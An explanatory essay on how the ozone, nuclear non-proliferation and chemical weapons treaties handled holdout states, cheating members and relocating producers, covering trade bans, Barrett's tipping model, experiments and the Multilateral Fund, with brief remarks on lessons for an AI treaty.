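# How past treaties on global risks dealt with holdout states and rule-breaking producers, and what follows for AI developers

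## Three treaties and the states and producers outside them

A treaty on a global risk is an agreement in which states limit or ban an activity that can do harm far beyond the country where it takes place. Three such treaties have operated for decades. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 covers nuclear weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other toxic weapons. Each had states that refused to join and members or firms that broke its rules. An agreement to restrain the most capable artificial intelligence systems would probably have the same problems, because a government could refuse to sign or a company could ignore the limits.

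Here, a holdout is a state that could join a treaty but does not. A non-party is any state that the treaty does not legally bind, for whatever reason, so the term covers holdouts and some other states. A noncompliant producer is a firm or state enterprise that makes what the rules forbid, whether inside or outside a member state.

### What each treaty forbids, and who checks

The Montreal Protocol caps how much of certain chemicals a country may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. The best known of these chemicals are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once widely used in making refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs rise to the stratosphere, where their chlorine breaks down the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The 1987 text required members to freeze their CFC use and then halve it by the end of the century; later amendments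 required a full phase-out and added more chemicals. The caps apply to countries, and each government is responsible for controlling its own factories. Every member has duties, though poorer countries have later deadlines. The treaty has no international inspectorate. Governments send yearly figures to the Ozone Secretariat in Nairobi, and a committee of members takes up cases where the figures exceed the caps.

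The NPT sets different rules for different states. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and they commit to pursue disarmament, but the treaty sets no date by which they must give up their own weapons. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. States still outside the treaty can join only as non-nuclear members, as the Arms Control Association explains in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. India, which first tested in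 1974, seven years after the cut-off, would therefore have to give up its weapons to join.

The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons for every member, with no such privileged class, and requires members to destroy their existing stocks and weapons factories. Because weapons can be hard to tell from industrial chemicals, the treaty defines them by purpose. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, set the level of scrutiny. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin, which have high weapons value and little or no industrial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial use, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

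The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply. It had about 500 staff when the Arms Control Association last reviewed *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Members declare their weapons, weapons plants and relevant industrial sites, and inspectors visit to check that the declarations are accurate. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive body can stop it. This treaty has the strongest inspection powers of the three, but they apply only to members.

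### Membership today

| Treaty | Parties | Never signed or joined | Signed, never ratified | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 198 (197 states and the European Union) | None | None | None |
| NPT | 191 with North Korea, 190 without | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan | None | North Korea (announced 2003; members dispute its validity) |
| CWC | 193 | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | Israel | None |

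The NPT has two membership figures because its members have never agreed whether North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003, left in the way the treaty prescribes. The United Nations gave the higher figure, 191, when it reported on the *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* in May 2026.

South Sudan has seemed close to joining the CWC for years. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) announced a new step by the country towards joining, and the organisation's director-general at the time said he looked forward to welcoming it as the 194th party. OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) still lists South Sudan among the four states outside the treaty in August 2025, and the total was still 193 when members met in The Hague in November 2026, as TASS reported in *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. South Sudan has not joined the NPT either. The Nuclear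 Weapons Ban Monitor, in its profile *South Sudan*, urges it to join both treaties, and the NPT's number of parties has not changed since. Yet the country sends observers to OPCW meetings and takes part in briefings. It seems less to be refusing than to have more pressing business than ratifying weapons treaties, as a young state independent only since 2011. If so, the useful remedy is legal drafting help and regular visits.

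A treaty that nearly every state has joined can still have large gaps. Three of the four states that never joined the NPT have nuclear weapons, and so does the one that left. A count of members doesn't distinguish between the absence of Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and that of South Sudan, which has none.

### Free riding and leakage

A free rider is a state that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible government might choose this. Suppose ten countries all make CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 3 units of money, and each country's phase-out brings a benefit worth 1 unit to every one of the ten, through fewer skin cancers and less damage to crops. If all ten act, each receives 10, pays 3 and ends up 7 ahead. But a country that stays out while the other nine act receives 9 and pays nothing, so it ends up with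 2 more than if it had joined. The other nine have the same incentive, and if every country stays out, none of them gains anything.

If each phase-out had been worth 4 units to the country carrying it out, that country would have gained by acting alone and would have had no reason to free-ride. Whether a treaty has a free-rider problem is therefore partly an empirical question about how much each state gains from its own restraint.

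Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places where the restriction does not apply. For example, a firm in a member country might own a factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. When the phase-out makes the factory worthless there, the firm ships the equipment to a non-party and keeps selling to its old customers. The member's production falls by 1,000 tonnes, but if the relocated factory makes as much as before, the ozone layer gains nothing. CFCs last for decades and mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same harm wherever it is released. If the relocated factory made only 600 tonnes, leakage would be 60 per cent and the net cut would be 400 tonnes.

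Free riding and leakage reinforce each other. Leakage does more harm than a mere failure to help because it undoes part of what other states have done. It also gives the host country jobs and export income that it would lose by joining the treaty, so a state that was once indifferent to the treaty may have a reason to oppose it five years later.

The drafters in Montreal anticipated this. *Article 4* of the Protocol, as published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The imaginary firm could then no longer supply its home market from abroad. The article places weaker limits on the move itself. Members must "discourage" the export of CFC technology to non-parties, and they may not offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for exporting CFC plants to them.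 A firm willing to fund its own move could still relocate, but it would have fewer customers.

### Kinds of outsider

States stay outside a treaty, or break it from within, for very different reasons. What can be done depends on the reason, because a measure that works well with one kind of state can be useless or harmful with another.

A free rider wants a treaty's benefits without contributing to them. South Korea is the usual example. It joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1992, when the trade ban already threatened its exporters. Such a government does not object to the treaty's aim, so changing its incentives is enough to bring it in. Members can close their markets to it if it stays out, or pay some of its costs if it joins.

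Neither measure addresses an objection of principle. India has long regarded the NPT's two classes of member as unfair, and in October 2017 its representative told a United Nations committee that the question of joining as a non-nuclear state "does not arise". In the same speech he supported full implementation of the NPT by the states that belong to it, as Tasleem records in *Non-NPT Nuclear-Armed States and the NPT*. An objector to the terms needs different terms, and if the members will not reopen the treaty, the most the objector can get is an arrangement alongside it. India also wants its weapons for security, and outsiders can only guess how strongly it would still object on principle if that concern went away.

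Pakistan is a plainer case of a state that wants the weapon for its security. It ties nuclear disarmament to limits on conventional forces, so that a stronger rival could not overpower it with ordinary arms. Its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, is a fair test, in Tasleem's account, of what inducements can achieve with such a state. Pakistan passed a strict export control law in 2004, after the scandal over the nuclear smuggling network of its scientist A. Q. Khan, but it would not give up anything more for membership than India would. It was willing to improve its export controls but not to give up its arsenal. Persuading it to disarm would require changing the threat it sees, through a settlement with India or a guarantee it trusted, and no trade rule can do that.

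Taiwan cannot join these treaties now because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It is therefore an outsider but not a holdout, and pressing it to join would be pointless. A workable alternative is to let it take on the duties without membership, as it has in the nuclear field by accepting full IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspection and accounting. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol similarly lets members go on importing from a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds it in full compliance. Without such a clause, a trade ban punishes an outsider for its status even when it follows the rules.

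North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT. The treaty allows any member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A member can therefore threaten to leave, which gives it leverage that a holdout lacks. Iran now has this leverage. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that in September, after the American and Israeli attacks that began in February 2026, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said a decision on withdrawal would depend on how Washington behaved. On 12 November a senior clerical body, the Assembly of Experts, called on the authorities to discuss leaving. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that the foreign ministry still maintained that Iran was a member and bound by its duties. Any remedy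 for a state like this has to come before it leaves, and force is risky because an attack can give the state a reason to leave.

When a treaty member cheats, the others have a legal case against it because it accepted the rules, and under the CWC they also have inspectors who can gather evidence. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, and OPCW investigations later found that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in 2026, after a new government had opened undeclared sites to inspectors, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*. The suspension seems to have had little effect on the old government. Powerful members are even harder to discipline. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement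 to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia in November 2026 of breaking the CWC by using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The OPCW's strongest measure is to refer a case to the United Nations, where Russia can veto any action by the Security Council.

Some members breach a treaty because they cannot comply, not because they are cheating. The United States declared 27,771 tonnes of the most dangerous class of chemical weapons and had until April 2012 to destroy its whole stockpile, but it finished in July 2023. Destroying nerve agent safely is slow and expensive. Nobody needed to suspect the Americans of hiding a reserve, since they had declared the stock and inspectors could follow its destruction. The sensible response to a member in this position is more time, or money and engineers if the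 state is poor. The OPCW had already granted extensions to nearly every possessor state in 2006. Penalties would not have sped up the work, and they might have led other members to declare less.

A state can fit several of these categories at once, or move from one to another. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* records that North Korea both violated its NPT duties and announced its withdrawal. It went from cheating to leaving, and by most accounts it was seeking security all along. A government that mistakes such a state for a free rider will offer it money, but not enough to make it comply.

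A private producer that evades its own government is a different problem, because the treaty does not bind it. The best-known example is the small factories in eastern China that went on making the banned gas CFC-11. Only the state can reach such producers, through its police and courts, so the CWC requires each member to pass laws that forbid people under its jurisdiction to do what the treaty forbids the state. A trade ban on the whole country would hurt a government that the producer has also deceived. That government needs evidence of where the banned substance comes from and enough inspectors to act on it. The problem is harder when local officials know about the factory and ignore it. A rise in atmospheric CFC-11 does not show whether a government has lost control of a producer and needs help, or is protecting one and should be pressured.

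## Trade bans on countries outside the ozone treaty

A trade ban can change what a government gains by staying outside a treaty, though it cannot find a hidden factory. The negotiators in Montreal hoped a ban would draw every country in and keep the CFC industry from moving to any country that still refused. Earlier agreements had also restricted trade, but according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study from an organisation of mostly rich market economies, the Protocol was the first to make such restrictions part of a full package of measures on a global problem.

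### What Article 4 covers

The trade bans began in January 1990 with a ban on imports of the main CFCs and of halons, which are fire-fighting gases that also destroy ozone.

The negotiators were more lenient about exports at first. The 1987 text banned sales to non-parties only for developing-country members, and only from 1993. Rich members could keep selling, but from that year they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. For example, a country that made 1,000 tonnes of CFCs and exported 200 to a non-party would previously have counted 800 tonnes as consumption. Under the 1993 rule it would count all 1,000, and would have to cut another 200 tonnes to stay under the same cap. According to the OECD study, the rule was meant to give exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced this arrangement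 with a ban on exports to non-parties for all members.

As members added chemicals to the treaty, they added bans to match.

| Chemicals | Import ban from | Export ban from |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and other CFCs | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HBFCs | June 1995 | June 1995 |
| HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |

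Paragraph 9 of the amended Article 4, as UNEP publishes it, counts a state as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted, so a country can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another. Governments ratified the amendments slowly. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990 and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Article 4 therefore put pressure on parties that had not ratified the amendments as well as on states that had never joined the Protocol.

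The trade bans also covered goods containing the chemicals. Members drew up a list of six groups: air conditioners for cars and trucks, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastic foam. The list took effect in May 1992, and members had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties. Any member that had objected to the list did not have to follow it. Members never made lists for the chemicals they added to the treaty later. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before an import ban could start, and by then the main producers had joined.

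The rules on technology and export credit became only slightly stricter over time. Members now undertake to discourage exports of CFC technology to countries outside the treaty "to the fullest practicable extent". Paragraph 7 exempts equipment that recycles, contains or destroys the chemicals, or that helps to develop alternatives, so outsiders could still buy what they needed to comply.

A country could also escape the bans without joining the treaty if it complied and submitted data to prove it. The 1987 version of this exemption, in paragraph 8, covered only imports, while the amended version also covers exports. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, a list of the relevant decisions, shows that members applied the paragraph to Colombia at their fourth meeting, in 1992. The later decisions that name countries concern states that had not yet ratified the Beijing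 Amendment, including Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and later Kenya, Haiti and Bolivia. No decision title on the list names Taiwan. The exemption is worded for a "State", so Taiwan's access to it would have depended on how broadly members interpreted that word.

### Goods that show no trace of CFCs

The negotiators had planned to go further. Paragraph 4 gave members five years to decide whether they could ban or restrict imports from non-parties of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In the 1980s manufacturers made a huge range of such goods. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, and food companies used them for flash freezing.

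The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, looked into this in 1993. A laboratory could find traces of the chemical in some products, but only at great expense, and would find none in others, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. The panel judged that the cost of testing far outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer and advised against a ban. The parties agreed at their meeting in Bangkok that year, but asked the panel to review the question periodically, so they could still legally revive the idea.

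The same difficulty came up with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers and shippers use to kill pests. Customs officers can stop a cylinder of it, but they have practically no way to verify whether someone fumigated a crate of fruit with it. When members extended Article 4 to methyl bromide in 1997, they banned trade with non-parties in the gas, including cans and cylinders of it, but not in goods fumigated with it.

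Border inspections can detect a banned substance or a device that contains it, but not a banned production step that leaves no trace in the product. Treaty members could have asked for factory certificates instead, but they would have had to trust a non-member's paperwork or send inspectors into a country that had refused the treaty. An import ban on products made with a forbidden AI model would face the same problem.

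### How a ban can tip the balance

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has given the best-known account of why the trade ban should work. Game theorists call the free-rider problem a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Barrett argues that a trade ban can change the game so that a country's best choice depends on how many others have joined.

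His 2016 paper on the subject contains a simple model. Lecture slides on it, Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), set out the payoffs. There are N identical countries. Phasing out CFCs costs a country Y, and each phase-out brings every country a benefit of bY, where b is a small fraction. Members and non-members do not trade with each other, and each loses g for every partner on the other side. If z other countries have joined, a country that must choose compares two sums:

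- Join: bY(z + 1) − g(N − z − 1)
- Stay out: bYz + Y − gz

A joiner enjoys the benefit of z + 1 phase-outs, its own included, and loses its trade with everyone still outside. A country that stays out enjoys the benefit of z phase-outs, keeps the Y it would have spent, and loses its trade with the z members. Joining pays when

z > [(1 − b)Y + g(N − 1)] / 2g

With 100 countries, a cost of 10 and a b of 0.02, each phase-out gives every country 0.2. If each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5, the right-hand side is 59.3, so a country gains by joining once 60 others have joined. If each lost partner costs only 0.05, the right-hand side is 147.5. Since there are only 99 other countries, a country would not gain by joining even if all of them had joined.

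| Other countries that have joined | Join (g = 0.5) | Stay out (g = 0.5) | Join (g = 0.05) | Stay out (g = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −49.3 | 10.0 | −4.8 | 10.0 |
| 59 | −8.0 | −7.7 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| 60 | −7.3 | −8.0 | 10.3 | 19.0 |
| 99 | 20.0 | −19.7 | 20.0 | 24.9 |

With the costlier ban, there are two stable outcomes. If no country has joined, none wants to be first, because the first to join would lose all its trade. If every country has joined, the threat of losing trade keeps them all in, and no trade is actually lost because there are no outsiders. Each country is better off in the second outcome, with 20 rather than 10.

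The formula adds two terms, half the number of other countries and (1 − b)Y/2g. The first term is there because a country loses trading partners whether it joins or stays out. Until half of the others have joined, it would lose more trade by joining than by staying out, even before it spends anything on the phase-out. However severe the ban, a treaty among identical countries therefore needs more than half of them as members before the rest want to join. No number of members is enough unless losing every trading partner would hurt a country more than the net cost of complying, which in the example requires a g of about 0.1 or more.

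Getting past the halfway mark depends more on trust than on punishment. Barrett (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, called the international system very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. A treaty can help by including an entry-into-force rule, which sets the number of ratifications it needs before it binds anyone. If that number is set at the tipping point, an early signatory risks nothing, because either enough others follow to make joining worthwhile or the treaty never takes effect and no one has any obligations under it.

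Real countries used very different amounts of CFCs and halons, unlike the identical countries in the model, and this made the first step easier than in the model. In 1986 the United States used 364,000 tonnes, weighted by the harm the chemicals do, the European Community used 343,000, and India used 2,390. Once the Americans and the Europeans had joined, outsiders had lost access to the largest markets, so they were under more pressure to join than the number of members would suggest.

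### South Korea

South Korea, which joined in 1992, looks like the kind of country the model describes. The OECD study treats it as perhaps the most important example of the ban's effect. Denying it the chemicals would not have been enough, because its factories made 52 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990, up from 36 per cent in 1989, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put the cost of adapting far above the aid it could expect. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were both in the treaty.

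South Korea's case is evidence about the threat of a trade ban more than about a ban in operation. Televisions and circuit boards were made with CFC solvents but were not on the list of goods containing CFCs. When South Korea joined the treaty, members had not yet decided whether to ban goods made with these solvents. A year later, they decided that they could not. So if the South Korean government joined because it feared for its electronics exports, it feared a ban that never came and that customs officers could not have enforced. This need not count against the ban, because an exporter that has to plan years ahead cannot dismiss a threat in a treaty just because nobody has worked out the testing. But a similar threat might not work again, now that the reason members dropped this one is on record.

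The South Korean government had other reasons to join. The public had grown worried about the ozone layer. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and could hope for money and technical help, and the large multinational producers had made clear that CFCs had no future. Money is probably the weakest explanation, because South Korea's developing-country status changed back and forth with its consumption per head, and it eventually agreed not to draw on the fund for developing countries.

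Joining the treaty did not bring quick cuts either. South Korea used 11,500 tonnes of CFCs and halons in 1986 and 13,100 in 1994, two years after it joined. The treaty allowed this because developing members did not have to freeze their use until 1999. The trade ban may have secured South Korea's membership, but the phase-out depended on a separate timetable.

### Statistics and a laboratory test

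Any one country could be a special case, so it helps to look at the order in which many countries ratified. If governments were free riding, a neighbour joining would give them no new reason to join, and might even make them less inclined to. If the tipping argument is right, each accession should make the next more likely. Ulrich Wagner, an economist, tested this with a statistical model of treaty ratification. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports his finding that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt, because of the trade restriction.

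This is the most direct support for the tipping argument, but it depends on separating two explanations that are hard to tell apart. Governments may ratify at around the same time because they are reacting to each other, or because they are all reacting to the same event, such as an offer of money or a cheaper refrigerant. Because there is only one ozone treaty to study, researchers can separate the two only by making assumptions about what each government would have done on its own.

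Barrett and Dannenberg ran a laboratory experiment, which let them set the incentives. They recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in anonymous groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, a player handed in either a red card, which contributed to the common good, or a black card, which did not. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods, and players received four euro cents for every token they earned.

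The groups played two games. In the unlinked game, players kept their trade whichever card they played. A black card always earned its owner three tokens more than a red one, though the whole group did better if everyone played red. In the linked game, players who handed in different colours lost their trade with each other. For half of the groups, each trading partner was worth three tokens, so red was the better card if at least three others played it. For the other half, a partner was worth one token, so red was better only if all four others played it.

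After five rounds of the unlinked game, the groups voted four times, each time choosing the game for the next five rounds. Under one rule, a single vote for linkage imposed it on the whole group. The other rule worked like a treaty that needs a minimum number of members to take effect. Linkage needed three of five votes where trade was valuable and four where it was not. If it passed, everyone who had voted for it had to play red.

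| Value of a trading partner | How groups chose linkage | Groups that tried it, out of 20 | How it went | Red cards in linked groups, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | One vote | 19 | 15 coordinated well, 4 failed | 94% |
| 3 tokens | Treaty | 19 | Almost all coordinated well | 99% |
| 1 token | One vote | 20 | Fewer than half coordinated | 72% |
| 1 token | Treaty | 15 | All coordinated | 100% |

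Groups that stayed with the unlinked game ended badly, with red cards making up only 17 to 36 per cent of the cards they played in the last five rounds. Linkage clearly could rescue cooperation, but when trade was worth little and any one player could start the linked game, the groups that played it did not earn significantly more than the others. In 15 of 18 cases, a group that failed to coordinate either kept failing or gave up on linkage. The treaty rule avoided this problem but delayed linkage. When a partner was worth one token, only 40 per cent of treaty groups chose linkage at the first vote, while all groups did so where one vote was enough.

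Barrett and Dannenberg also ran a version that required the same majority but left those who voted for linkage free to play black afterwards. It did no better than the one-vote rule, so the majority requirement helped only when players knew that the others were bound by their votes.

The experimenters chose payoffs that made successful linkage possible. Their results are evidence about whether people can reach the good outcome when the incentives allow it, but not about whether the incentives allowed it for countries facing Article 4 in 1990. The five players were also equals, and none held a position like that of the United States.

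### Separating the ban from the money

The threat of a trade ban does not seem to have been enough by itself to bring developing countries into the treaty. The ban had been in the treaty's public text since September 1987, but apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the 1990 London meeting, where members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. India and China had said openly that they would join only if there was enough money. Membership rose quickly after the meeting.

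This doesn't prove that the money caused the jump in membership after 1990. The import ban on CFCs began in January 1990 and the funding deal came later that year, so either could have caused it. Substitutes were also arriving at about the same time, since DuPont, the largest American producer, had said in 1986 that it could sell them in volume within five years. The OECD study, written when the events were recent, judged it impossible to separate the causes. But Duncan Brack's book on the trade provisions concluded, according to its publisher, Routledge, that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories. The two sources are not independent, because the OECD took much of its evidence, including part of its account of Korea, from Brack.

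A better clue is that India and China held out for money. Both had huge home markets and could have supplied themselves with CFCs, so a trade ban threatened them less than it threatened South Korea, which could also have supplied itself but depended on exports. This is roughly the pattern the model predicts, with a high g for South Korea and a low g for India and China. The OECD similarly holds that the fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that their membership then left so small a market outside the treaty that practically every other country had reason to join.

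The worked example shows why a trade ban and a fund are stronger together. With a loss of 0.05 per partner, the ban alone could never get a country to join. If a fund pays 8 of the 10 units that a phase-out costs, the same ban is enough to bring a country in once 68 others have joined. This suggests that it makes little sense to divide the credit between them, since a ban that achieves nothing alone may be decisive when a fund covers most of the cost.

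Some of the ban's apparent effect was probably ordinary commerce. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from non-parties was not due to begin until after the list of goods took effect in May 1992. Foreign buyers had already turned away from refrigerators made with CFCs, whether out of concern for the ozone layer or because they expected the rules to tighten. The change in demand helped persuade China to bring forward its own phase-out date by five years.

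There may also have been little free riding for the ban to overcome. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes the treaty's success largely to favourable conditions: an easily understood danger, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that outweighed the costs for most countries. For some influential states, the benefit (b in the model) was large enough to justify acting alone, without a ban. That is plausible for the United States, which had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. It is much less plausible for a country like South Korea, where adapting looked expensive and almost all the benefit of its own phase-out would have gone to others. If the ban mattered, it mattered most for middle-sized exporters like South Korea.

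The trade bans probably also achieved their other aim, which was to keep the industry from moving abroad. By 1997 researchers had documented very few cases of firms shifting CFC production to escape the rules. But firms also had fewer places to move as more countries joined the treaty, so whatever led those countries to join also helped prevent relocation.

### Would members have carried out the threat?

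The threat of a trade ban will push a government to join the treaty only if it believes that members will stop trading with it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that for a climate treaty, trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate.

In his own model, the threat to ban trade becomes more credible as more countries join, but the treaty needs it most at the beginning. If each lost trading partner costs a country 0.5 units, a member that enforces the ban against 40 outsiders loses 20 units, twice the cost of the phase-out. Against a single outsider it loses 0.5, while the outsider loses 49.5. Retaliation makes the problem worse. William Nordhaus, an economist who proposed a "climate club" with tariffs on outsiders, assumed that outsiders would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg consider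 such a promise worthless, and they show that if outsiders can retaliate, a treaty needs more members before it reaches its tipping point.

The threat to ban CFC imports from outsiders was unusually believable because the ban protected members' industries as well as the ozone layer. Members who had closed their own factories did not want foreign competitors to take over the business. Members also gave up little, since they stopped trading with outsiders in only a few chemicals and six groups of products. However, such a narrow ban puts little pressure on a country that exports none of those things.

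### The conflict with trade law

Article 4 also requires trade restrictions that most trading nations had promised each other not to impose. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, generally forbids import and export bans and requires each member to treat every other member as well as it treats any country. A state that buys methyl chloroform from countries in the ozone treaty but refuses it from a WTO member outside the treaty would seem to break both rules.

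Article XX of the GATT allows exceptions for trade restrictions that are necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also allows them for restrictions that relate to conserving an exhaustible natural resource, if the government restricts its own producers or consumers too. In either case, the restrictions must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position or be a disguised way of protecting domestic industry.

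Article 4 has good arguments in its favor, several of which the OECD study sets out. The ozone layer is a resource that can run out, members impose stricter limits on themselves than on their trade, and scientific panels advise them on what is needed. The exemption for outsiders who comply is especially useful, because it lets members say that they discriminate by conduct and not by membership. Article 4 is most open to challenge on whether its restrictions are "necessary". Trade panels in earlier cases, none of which involved an environmental treaty, had refused to call a measure necessary if the government could reasonably have used one less harmful to trade. An outsider could have argued that money alone would have persuaded it to join. A ban on goods made with CFCs would also have raised a dispute over whether a state may treat two identical products differently because of how a factory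 made them. Members dropped that ban on practical grounds, which also avoided the legal dispute.

The record to 1997 shows no court or panel ruling on whether the original bans were lawful. By that year the Protocol had more members than the WTO. Only 24 countries remained outside, with about 120 million people and no significant production or use of the chemicals, and most were new states or states at war. The lack of a case shows that governments accepted the bans or saw nothing to gain by challenging them, but it doesn't settle whether the bans were legal.

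Later treaties have not much clarified the legal position. In 2019, Barrett and Dannenberg described the WTO's stance on tariffs to enforce climate agreements as ambiguous, though its rulings suggested that it would be more likely to accept measures agreed by many states than those imposed by one. Article 4 was backed almost from the start by an agreement among most of the world's CFC producers. A small group of states that banned products from large trading powers would have much less international agreement to cite in its defence, and its opponents would have far more reason to sue.

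## Money, extra time and substitutes for countries slow to join

The ozone treaty's members used trade bans to discourage countries from staying out, and they also made it easier to join. They first gave developing countries more time to comply, and when that did not bring in India and China, they offered money.

### Ten more years

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten years longer than rich ones to meet the limits. To qualify, a country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. More than 140 countries received the delay, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024), a review of the treaty's lessons for health negotiators. Rich countries eventually had to stop using the main CFCs by the end of 1995. Developing countries had to freeze their use in July 1999 and stop by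 2010.

The OECD study gives two reasons for the delay. It would cushion the cost of switching to more expensive substitutes and do little extra damage, because the countries that qualified used so little. Rich countries could also make up to 15 per cent more than their own limits allowed, partly to supply developing countries, which then had less need to build their own factories.

The argument about low use was true per person but could fail badly for a whole country. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1990, so it could have used about 330,000 tonnes a year and still qualified, nearly as much as the United States used in 1986. Its actual use was far lower but grew by more than 12 per cent a year between 1986 and 1997 (World Bank 2014). At that rate use triples in ten years, so a government that accepted only the delay would have had to convert an industry three times the size when the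 delay ended. Substitutes might have become cheaper in the meantime, but in the late 1980s neither India nor China could count on that.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis of the treaty, treats the grace period as a cause of instability. A country could join, keep its trade with members for ten years, and leave when the limits became a burden. No country has done so, but by the time the freeze began in 1999, members were paying developing countries to comply, so nobody knows how many would have stayed without the payments.

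The delay also split the world market between old and new equipment. In 1997 African governments complained that imports such as used refrigerators were prolonging their dependence on CFCs and would raise their costs later. They wanted controls on exports of this equipment, but the other members agreed only to recommend such controls, according to the OECD.

### The Multilateral Fund

Rich members pay into the Multilateral Fund according to the scale that sets their United Nations dues, and may give up to a fifth of their share as direct aid to a country of their choice. An Executive Committee of seven donor and seven recipient governments decides which projects to pay for. It aims for consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither group can set conditions or approve spending without the other's support. The World Bank and three United Nations agencies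 run the projects.

The Fund pays only "incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears because of the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new machinery to stop using CFCs, and the new process saves it $500,000 in running costs. Its incremental cost is $1.5 million. If the owner also wants to double the factory's output, the owner has to pay for the expansion. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes patents and royalties, retraining, imports of substitutes, higher running costs for a limited period, and the early closure of plants that made the banned chemicals. It also says the Fund should choose the cheapest effective option and not pay twice for the same item.

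Members set the first budget at $160 million for 1991–93 and added $80 million to cover the accession of India and China. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries did not make full use of their strong bargaining position. Later spending fits that view. The Fund spent $440 million on a single programme in China, so the $80 million for both countries must have been far less than the full cost of their compliance.

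They gained a promise of more to come, and the treaty gave them some protection if the promise failed. Under its terms, developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and the transfer of technology. If rich members stopped paying, poorer ones would have a ready excuse for missing their targets, but donors could also withhold money from a poorer member that fell behind.

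Donors did use this leverage. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) found that the treaty's compliance committee had helped make funding conditional on countries reporting their baseline data, the figures from which later cuts are measured. The members made one threat to remove funding, against Mauritania, and it worked almost immediately. But getting a government to report figures is much easier than getting it to close an industry, and Victor notes that the committee's direct influence was visible only where countries could comply fairly easily.

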